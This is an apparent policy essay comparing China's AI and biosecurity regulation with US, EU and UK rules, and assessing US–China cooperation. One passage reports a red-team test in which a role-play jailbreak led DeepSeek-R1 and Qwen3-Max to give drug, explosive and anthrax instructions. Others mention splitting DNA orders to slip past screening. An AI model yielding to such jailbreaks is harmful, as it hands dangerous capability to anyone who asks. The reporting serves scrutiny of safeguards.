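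*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that Moonshot's technicians said its researchers preferred open release because of what it let them build, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance publishes some models and keeps others closed. Commercial pressure could therefore lead Chinese companies to release fewer model weights before any safety rule does.

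Defenders of Chinese developers can also correctly point out that OpenAI, Meta and Mistral release weights too. The US government has encouraged the practice, and bturtel reports in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that OpenAI acknowledged Chinese competition as a motive for releasing its gpt-oss models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" promote open AI while leaving most of the risks unaddressed.

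The reply is a good defence against the charge that China behaves worse than everyone else, but a weaker argument that Chinese releases do no harm. Someone seeking dangerous help will choose the most capable model available, so the danger depends mainly on how capable the best open model is, not on how many there are. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open models are currently Chinese. If the best Chinese open model were four months behind the frontier and the best Western one ten months behind, Chinese restraint would delay public access to a dangerous capability by about six months, while Western restraint alone would not delay it.

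A six-month delay could allow time to prepare vaccines or better screening, but to prevent access for longer, every country that publishes capable models would have to hold back the same kinds. Hall quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that limits on American developers would keep similar capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. A Chinese official could make the same argument about limits on Chinese developers.

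### Safety or commercial advantage

The October draft reflects both safety and economic motives, in proportions that vary by item. A government worried only about safety would look hardest at the public release of powerful models, which the draft makes easy, and would have little reason to put AI controls in the same package as solar panels. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best technology. China has used the catalogue this way before. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that the commerce ministry added technology for personalised recommendations in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump's executive order against TikTok. That gave Beijing a say over any sale of the app's algorithm.

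Releasing models openly also has strategic value for China. Cheung and Wang argue that it helps China work around American limits on computing power, enlarges the market for Chinese chips and spreads Chinese technical standards to developing countries. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, ties the strategy to China's industrial dominance. Beijing would therefore lose more by restricting open releases than by restricting a private sale, though the releases can still be sincere and help the people who use them.

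The proposed ban on exporting technology for producing malicious code is a more convincing safety measure, because the ministry justifies it partly by the danger that criminals or terrorists could obtain the technology. The pathogen controls are the most convincing, because there is little money in selling a gain-of-function platform, and China has required licences for dangerous microbes since 2002, long before its biotechnology industry had much to protect. China has put its strictest export rules on the biological goods most obviously suited to weapons, while a published model that could help someone use them needs at most an automatic licence.

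## Whether rules made to protect the regime reduce catastrophic risk

China's export licences for pathogens protect people abroad as well as at home, but sceptics doubt that Chinese regulators usually act for this reason. They argue that Chinese regulation is meant first to protect Communist Party rule from political, social and foreign threats, and that it reduces catastrophic risk only where the two aims overlap. Even if they are right about the motive, they could underestimate how much the rules reduce catastrophic risk, because a government that fears unrest has good reason to fear a pandemic.

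### Political security in the rules

In the National People's Congress Standing Committee's 2024 text of the Biosecurity Law, Article 1 lists state security first among the law's aims, ahead of people's life and health. Article 3 requires biosecurity work to follow the "overall national security outlook", a concept Xi Jinping introduced in 2014 that extends national security well beyond armies and spies to fields such as food, data and disease. Under the National Security Law of 2015, the people's security is the purpose of national security work, but its root is political security, which in practice means Party rule.

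Article 85 includes public order in its definition of a major emerging infectious disease. In the National People's Congress's English translation, such a disease is one that endangers health or life and "leads to social panic".

However, Chinese officials worried about epidemics long before they described them as a threat to the state. *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) traces Chinese thinking on biosecurity from an early emphasis on public health and farming, through SARS, to its later inclusion in national security.

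The political motive is plainer in AI. The generative AI rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the national standard treats subversion and separatism as violations of them. Sheehan traces the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms to a 2017 Party backlash against ByteDance, whose news apps let software choose what people read. The Party saw this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda. The final rule requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

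But the 2021 rule gained other aims as it moved through the bureaucracy. Academics and journalists had documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous work, so the final text protects workers scheduled by algorithms. It also bars excessive price discrimination. Sheehan therefore considers information control a central goal of China's AI rules, but not the only one.

### Reusing registries and identity checks

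Sheehan takes the rules seriously mainly because they create tools that officials can reuse. The 2021 rule set up a registry where developers report how they trained an algorithm and on which datasets, and file a security self-assessment. Regulators reused the registry for synthetic media in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. Each new rule was easier to write because part of the system already existed. Sheehan thinks the same tools could serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight in another.

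To use the registry against catastrophic risk, the CAC would have to change the filing requirement as well as the form. Companies now have to file if their product could influence public opinion. The CAC would need a new trigger, such as a model's capability in biology or the computing power used to train it. The staff who check filings would also need training in subjects far from their present work.

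The identity checks come closer to reducing catastrophic risk in their current form. The rule on synthetic media requires users to register under their real names, so if someone kept asking a chatbot for help with a dangerous virus, the company could identify them to the police. That might deter an amateur, but it wouldn't affect someone running a downloaded model at home, or most users abroad. The checks also make it easier for police to find dissidents.

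In every example Sheehan gives, regulators reused their tools for online services and their content. Sheehan's argument about what China could do quickly is sound, but regulators have not yet used these tools to address weapons or loss of control over AI.

### Whether a catastrophe would threaten the Party

Epidemics have already caused political unrest in China. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against the zero-Covid controls, some calling for Xi to step down, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. An AI system that nobody could shut down would also be outside the Party's control. On this argument, China's leaders would want to contain both dangers even if they had no concern for people abroad.

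Their statements on AI show growing concern. The table leaves out the November 2026 essay in *Qiushi* because no leader signed it.

| Date | Speaker or meeting | Message on AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, at Davos | Unchecked competition is a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect |
| February 2025 | Politburo session on public safety | AI risk belongs with disasters, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity |
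| April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo session on AI | AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities |
| April 2025 | Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security | AI could reshape civilisation, global power and the way societies are governed |
| September 2026 | Xi, at the White House | The two countries can jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI |
| November 2026 | Xi, in Shenzhen | AI should stay under human control |

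Concordia AI notes that Chinese officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they did so in finance, government action followed. Its *AI Safety in China #20* also calls the April 2025 session where Xi spoke a strong signal of the leadership's focus on both AI development and safety, and says it was the first time the Chinese government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. ChinaTalk also found Xi's proposals much more specific than earlier policy statements. A speech like this matters even if it contains no rule, because it gives everyone lower down "something to cite", as Sheehan observes in a remark cited by The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Nathan Goes to China #3*.

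However, the official summary of the speech, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has only one paragraph on risk. Most of the others cover chips, research, industry, talent and funding. Concordia AI adds that the summary does not mention generative AI or human-level AI, and that the invited lecturer specialized in computer vision. When the Politburo discussed future industries in January 2026, Xi's theme was breakthroughs, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).

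The AI danger the Party fears most may also not be the one that worries safety researchers. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. At a Politburo session on internet control in November 2025, Xi seemed to think AI would help the Party control online debate more than it would threaten that control, according to the translators' introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). That view would give him a reason to want more AI.

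Calling AI a matter of national security can justify either caution or speed, so it also leaves the question open. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, has used the idea to argue for putting existential risk on the security agenda. An essay from a think tank close to the security authorities listed both AI-driven disasters and falling behind other countries as dangers. The *Qiushi* essay warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations but did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*.

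There is good evidence that China's talk of AI safety has a commercial motive, but not that it is just for show, since a government can want both safety and customers. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, quotes an official expert commentary saying that TC260's safety framework will help "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that leading Chinese scientists have mostly made their warnings in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, which suggests the warnings aren't meant to deceive foreigners. These scientists' labs differ in how much they work on safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities, while the Beijing Academy of AI has produced little safety research, even though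 its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has warned about advanced AI for a decade.

### Firms that are used to obeying

Chinese AI companies already have staff, software and procedures for doing what regulators ask. Alibaba described its own in an April 2025 report with a state standards institute. Alibaba says it tailors training data to Chinese regulations, keeps a library of pre-approved answers to common questions, screens users' questions and the model's replies, and attacks its own models before release to find weaknesses. A company with these systems could add a filter for pathogen questions far sooner than one without them.

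Companies that follow rules closely may still do little about dangers the rules don't mention. Concordia AI found that Alibaba's safety work mostly aimed at compliance with Chinese rules and standards, and that the company's report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

Safety rules can also conflict with Beijing's demands for growth. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that provincial governments and companies often override the rules when this happens, as they did with environmental rules in the 1990s. The State Council now wants AI to reach 70 percent of the economy and society within about two years. Colville's main recent example is Hello Auto, a self-driving car company that planned 70,000 vehicles by 2027. One of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan in 2025, although China had standards for such vehicles.

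One crash is weak evidence, because self-driving cars have hit people elsewhere too. The pattern in environmental policy has lasted longer and is better established. It suggests that a new duty to test for biological risk would work best if Beijing punished failures as firmly as it rewards growth.

### Attention to political content

Companies that spend time checking their models' political answers may have less time to check for dangerous ones. The national standard sets a minimum number of test questions for subversion but no minimum for weapons, so a company with a small safety team has a reason to focus it on subversion.

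Colville describes a 2025 test in which the China Media Project tried a simple role-play trick, known for about three years, on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both models gave instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. Colville asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI lags on such a basic safeguard.

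The result is worrying, but the group gave no success rate, and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. Censorship also may not be the cause, since American and French open models, whose developers aren't subject to Chinese censorship, have weak safeguards too. Political filtering could help, because a company that has learned to train a model to avoid one subject can use similar methods on another. The evidence better supports the criticism that Chinese regulators have not asked companies to do so.

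Colville also warns foreigners not to be mesmerised by promises that "well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI amplify. The warning has some merit because, as Logogram explains, experts in China generally avoid stating views that conflict with Party guidelines. What Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, leaves out therefore deserves as much attention as its findings. But it has criticised Alibaba for overlooking catastrophic risk and published unflattering tests of DeepSeek. Colville and Concordia AI disagree less about the present gaps than about the direction of policy. Concordia AI expects the leaders' signals to lead to concrete measures, while Colville expects "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict.

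### Hidden outbreaks and punished doctors

Early warnings save the most lives, but they also embarrass local officials. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals were treating far more SARS patients than the health ministry admitted. Later that month the government raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

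Something similar happened with Covid-19, when police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang. *Censored Contagion* (2020), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that the streaming platform YY began blocking terms about the outbreak on 31 December 2019. The messaging app WeChat blocked 516 keyword combinations over the next six weeks, including neutral references to official policy. The authorities closed a Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the day after it published the virus's genome in January 2020.

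Delay is harmful because infections multiply. If cases double every six days, hiding an outbreak for three weeks makes it about 11 times larger (2^3.5).

The Biosecurity Law is meant to stop officials and hospitals from hiding outbreaks. Medical institutions and staff who conceal or delay a report face a warning, while the institutions' directors face sanctions and may have their practice certificates suspended (Global Times, 2020). Under article 7, news media should also expose violations, though the Party controls them. But article 17 leaves announcing major incidents to government bodies and bans false information, so a doctor who finds a strange pneumonia is still safer telling superiors than telling the public.

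This division suits the central leadership, which wants to hear about an outbreak before anyone else. Beijing has also punished some of those responsible for cover-ups. After Li died of Covid-19, central investigators found the reprimand improper and Wuhan's police withdrew it. In both epidemics, though, the correction came after the disease had spread, and a warning that reaches only the central government does not help people in other countries.

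AI companies may face the same temptation to hide a dangerous failure. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the 2025 version of the Model AI Law, which the government has not adopted. It would protect employees who report serious risks or deliberately distorted safety assessments. It would also require internal and official reporting channels and ban retaliation.

In September 2026, China and the United States also set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. The channel will help only if officials report a failure at a Chinese company while it is still embarrassing. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) also proposes direct channels between the two countries' companies and researchers. These might carry a warning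 sooner if Chinese engineers could use them without fear of punishment.

### The military and the security agencies

The Biosecurity Law leaves the armed forces to the Central Military Commission, so civilian ministries have no clear power to inspect them. Military bodies still have a say in civilian policy through the national coordination group. The generative AI rules don't mention the military, but they cover only services for the public, so an army or police unit can use its own model without filing it with regulators. Outsiders can't check whether the separate military rules are strict.

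Jiang's disclosure in 2003 showed how such a division can go wrong, because the missing patients were in military hospitals. The boundary is also blurred in research. In *Pathogen as Policy*, a memo for the conservative US think tank Hudson Institute, Sobolik (2025) reports that a military laboratory worked with the Chinese company Synthgene on an mRNA vaccine project. It is not obvious whose inspectors would be responsible for an accident in such a project.

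The most serious allegation is that the military has worked on biological weapons. In its annual report on compliance with arms control treaties, the US State Department (2025) says China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s and that nobody has verified its dismantling, according to The Washington Times (2025). China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so on this account it broke the treaty for several years.

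The claims about China's current work are more tentative. The 2024 report referred to "possible development of toxins for military purposes", and that year the US government first raised concerns about research on marine toxins (The Washington Times (2024)). American reports state outright that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but express only concern about China's present activities.

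China says it has never had biological weapons and complies fully with the Biological Weapons Convention. It has also supported a binding inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. But The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials missed a planned private video meeting on the subject, citing technical problems, and The Washington Times (2022) reported that they refused to meet for a second year.

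The American reports give readers little basis for judging who is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence, though the criticism applied to the whole report and not just the pages on China. Sobolik makes stronger claims than the State Department on weaker evidence. He cites military scholars who wrote about genetic weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, which shows interest in the idea but not a programme. He also treats a US case against two Chinese nationals accused of smuggling a crop fungus as a sign that Beijing wants to be able to attack American food supplies, but the charges do not show that the Chinese government sent them.

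The allegations remain unproven, but China cannot easily disprove them, partly because of the military exemption. Rules for military AI are at an even earlier stage. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, the US government said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

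### When the two goals coincide

Protecting the Party and preventing a catastrophe are most likely to require the same rule under four conditions:

- The harm would fall on people in China or disrupt public order there.
- Officials can prevent it without admitting a failure in public.
- Prevention costs little in growth, technological progress or military strength.
- The people who must obey are civilians with no special protection.

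| Measure | Harm falls in China | No public admission | Low cost | Civilians only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Public warning of a new outbreak | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Biological tests before releasing model weights | Partly | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Slowing development to keep control of AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outside checks on military biology | Partly | No | No | No |

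China tightly controls human genetic material, which shows how hard officials will work when they see a foreign threat. Yet China does not require DNA screening, which meets the four conditions about as well as any safety measure could. A shared interest in safety is therefore not enough to produce a rule, because leaders also have to notice the danger and order a ministry to act. They notice political threats much sooner than technical ones.

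The goals of protecting the regime and reducing catastrophic risk conflict most over early warnings. A local official may protect the Party's reputation for a few weeks by concealing an outbreak, when other countries could still have contained it.

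## How China compares with the countries that fear its free-riding

A country can free-ride only on safety that others supply. If the United States and Europe left DNA orders unchecked and powerful AI models untested, China would have little to free-ride on, however lax its own rules were. China's critics supplied rather little safety until recently, though the United States tightened its rules on biosecurity and AI safety during 2026.

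### DNA screening laws in late 2026

Under a 2024 framework, the United States planned to require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that met baseline screening standards. The first stage, due on 26 April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A second stage, due in October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

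They missed the deadline by 15 months. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene:

1. The laboratory must use a certified supplier.
2. The supplier checks the customer and runs any sequence of 50 or more nucleotides through software that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified.
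3. If the software flags the order, it reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concerns it can't resolve.
4. The supplier keeps the records for at least eight years.

After a violation, the university can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The earlier rules left reporting to the supplier, so the direct reports also make it harder for a refused buyer to try another company unnoticed.

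The policy's main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal research money. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also wouldn't cover an operation like the illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, which Mehta and Hopkins mention as a reason for American calls for tighter controls. 王 (2026) reports further criticisms from American scientists in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to carry out its role.

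Two bipartisan bills would cover the whole American gene synthesis market. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, co-sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of federal oversight. The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, keeps compulsory screening but omits the NIST testing and the review. It dates from 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The House passed a separate bill on screening standards in July, according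 to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.

The delay has come despite support from industry. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints, also asks for compulsory records, so that investigators can trace a threat even if each piece of DNA looked harmless when the supplier sold it.

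The European Union has the most ambitious plan but no law yet. The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because member states' screening rules differ or don't exist. In June 2026, health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive but had only a first debate on the act (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* has been in place since October 2024, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. British ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation by August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

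| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody | None |
| United States | Policy issued, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of federal funding |
| European Union | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 | Would cover all businesses selling or making nucleic acids in the EU | Up to 5 percent of annual global revenue |
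| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, legislation under consideration | Nobody | None |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Would cover private companies | Left largely to later rules |

Until November 2026, China and its critics relied on much the same voluntary screening by large companies. The American policy is the first real difference between them, but companies inside the United States could still free-ride under it. According to its preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

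The difference will grow if the Biotech Act and the American bills pass, but other countries would still need similar laws. By the Institute for Progress's figures, compulsory screening in the EU and the United States would cover 36 percent of gene-length DNA providers, too few to give much protection in its model. Adding China would raise the figure to 69 percent, past the point where protection improves quickly. The real share would be higher, because some providers elsewhere screen voluntarily and some foreign suppliers screen to win American customers. Even so, China could contribute about as much to screening as the United States and the EU combined.

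### AI rules compared

China's filing system checks public chatbots before launch, but mainly for content. Western laws name catastrophic risks but mostly let companies release their models without approval.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that this group includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act, which the European Commission has been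 able to enforce with fines since August 2026.

The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and the most powerful models aren't exempt even if their weights are published. European law can therefore impose safety duties on a Chinese model released abroad, even though Chinese law doesn't regulate it there. Those duties would be difficult to enforce against a company with no office or sales in Europe.

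California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model could cause such an incident by helping someone make weapons, for example, or by escaping control. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, which China's filing rules exempt. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can't block a launch on the grounds that they are too high.

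New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027. Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so either law could be overturned.

Federal policy changed abruptly in 2026. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model posed too great a cybersecurity risk to release, and Trump then signed an executive order providing for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model's launch. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions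 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

| Rule | Legal force | Catastrophic risk | What the public can see | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Binding before public launch | No required test | Names of approved services | Refusal, removal, suspension |
| EU act and code | Act binding, code voluntary | Four named risks | Little, since the full reports go to the Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
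| California's SB 53 | Binding | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Safety plans and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Safety plans | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal arrangements | Voluntary on paper | Unclear | Almost nothing | Export controls, in June 2026 |

The US federal arrangements come closest to the Chinese system, because officials review models before release and can hold them back without publishing their criteria. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration would not say how its testing works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). An American complaint about secrecy in Chinese AI assessments would be fair, but it would also apply to the United States.

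China is behind the EU and California on catastrophic AI risk, since both at least require large developers to examine it. Their lead is recent, and neither has much of an enforcement record yet, whereas China's regulator has more experience controlling AI launches.

### China's record in shared institutions

China's main contribution to biosecurity norms is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, which grew out of a Chinese and Pakistani proposal for a scientists' code of conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, wrote the final text. The ten principles cover topics such as ethics, training, research management and publishing results. They are not binding, but institutions can adapt them for their own codes. The guidelines show that Chinese and American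 specialists can agree on what a careful laboratory should do, which makes it harder to blame the lack of stricter rules on a clash of values.

The convention's lack of inspectors is mostly not China's doing. From 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed. China has called for a binding protocol ever since. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention, but this would not revive the protocol.

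China deserves only partial credit for supporting inspections. A government risks little by supporting them while another blocks them, so China's policy has never been tested by a foreign team arriving to inspect a Chinese military laboratory. Beijing's refusal to meet American officials privately about their suspicions suggests it might be uncomfortable with such an inspection.

China's record on pandemics is similarly mixed. It now looks more cooperative than the United States in membership and funding, but not in sharing information about its own Covid-19 outbreak. China backed the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, and promised WHO $500 million over five years. The United States had left the negotiations in January and later left WHO. The agreement covers prevention, fair access to vaccines and the sharing of pathogen samples, but members postponed the annex on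 samples, and the agreement could not open for signature without it. China has still not given WHO its early Covid-19 data, which is the most useful thing it could provide.

China has usually signed general statements at AI summits. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. It attended the 2024 Seoul summit but did not sign its ministerial statement.

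China is also building institutions of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the reported members, but no major Western democracy. The organisation focuses on training and computing capacity for developing countries. Graylin agrees with critics that China intends it as a rival, but thinks its work overlaps with what the UN wants to do. So far the organisation offers little on catastrophic risk, and a country could gain a good deal from it without testing any models.

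### Acting at home and showing it

Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar, expects the most important AI safety measures to be domestic. In a passage that ChinaTalk quotes, he doubts that the two countries will agree on anything like "We do X because you've promised to do it too."

This is the argument for what ChinaTalk calls demonstrated cooperation, in which each side acts in its own interest and lets the other see it. Contingent cooperation, such as arms control, needs verification, which the two governments find hardest. Repeated demonstrations may build enough trust for such agreements later.

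For DNA screening, ChinaTalk proposes that the two countries first agree on a minimal baseline for which orders to screen, which sequences trigger a review and what a customer must prove. Each would then report totals, such as orders screened, the share of the market covered and the number of orders sent to a human reviewer. They would share details of suspicious customers later, if at all. Swiss-based groups such as IBBIS and SecureDNA could host the technical talks. ChinaTalk would keep the talks out of the Biological Weapons Convention and WHO, where old disputes over inspections and cheating could stall them.

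Later events support part of the argument. Washington issued its November policy without a Chinese promise, so it evidently did not need one. The policy will also produce evidence that foreigners can examine, such as which suppliers hold certificates. China has not responded with a rule of its own, though a month is too short a time to conclude much from that.

The American step also sets a weak example for China, because it covers only federal grantees, depends on money NIST may not receive, and could disappear under another president. If the United States wants to show China a serious screening system, passing S. 3741 or a similar bill would be more persuasive than raising the subject at a summit.

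A harder limit on this approach is that a buyer could order half of a dangerous sequence from a company in Boston and half from one in Shenzhen. Both companies might screen perfectly and find nothing, because neither half looks alarming alone. To catch the buyer, the companies or their governments would have to compare orders, which is contingent cooperation and has the same problems. ChinaTalk concedes this limit and says it also applies to benchtop machines.

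Leading by example also works less well when a safeguard could put a country at a strategic disadvantage. A government loses almost nothing by being the first to check DNA orders. If it were the first to slow its most advanced AI developers, it could lose ground to a rival that didn't follow, so each side would still want a promise from the other. Testing models for help with biological weapons falls in between, because testing does little to slow developers but acting on a bad result might slow them more.

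Wanting to sell in the American market could also lead more large Chinese exporters to adopt screening without a treaty. Some already screen voluntarily. Besides BGI and GenScript, Mehta and Hopkins name Tsingke Biotech as a participant in the industry's screening consortium.

### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

The United States and China held only one round of official AI talks before 2026, in Geneva in 2024. The talks achieved little, and one contributor to ChinaFile notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side. But Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima later that year that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

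Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The September meeting in Washington added the channel for reporting AI incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that he gave no details.

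In seven months, the meetings produced a dialogue, an incident channel and several statements about human control. Neither government appears to have published a shared test, a definition of an incident or any commitment on DNA screening. That is a thin result, although the incident channel could matter a great deal if somebody uses it.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai in July help explain the slow progress. Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. They most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from American sanctions and export control lists. Some argued that American limits on chips make safety worse, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. That argument is convenient for the people making it, and a company can always devote more of its chips to safety.

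The same conversations suggested a modest form of cooperation. Graylin expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI than to proposals about loss of control. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted procedures for avoiding collisions while remaining enemies. For AI, the equivalent might be a common list of incident types, a reporting form and thresholds for when one side should call the other. Sceptics reply that Beijing gives up little by making such offers. Graylin largely agrees about Beijing's motive but thinks an arrangement is worth having if it gives each side something new to check.

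### Who finds out when a rule fails

Comparing laws clause by clause makes China look better than it should, because the same gap in the rules is more dangerous in a country where journalists, courts and employees can't expose it.

If a failing has a 30 percent chance each year of being discovered and fixed in one country, and a 5 percent chance in another, it will last on average about three years in the first and 20 in the second.

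The United States and Britain have had many exposures of this kind. In 2006 the British newspaper *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered live anthrax in a sample that the US Army had supplied as dead, and investigators learned that an Army site in Utah had been sending out such samples for about a decade. Congress held public hearings. A Chinese science newspaper was even able to report the weaknesses of the new US screening policy, because American scientists had criticised it openly. In the case of the Shanghai gene-editing death, by contrast, foreign journalists published what Chinese officials had kept quiet.

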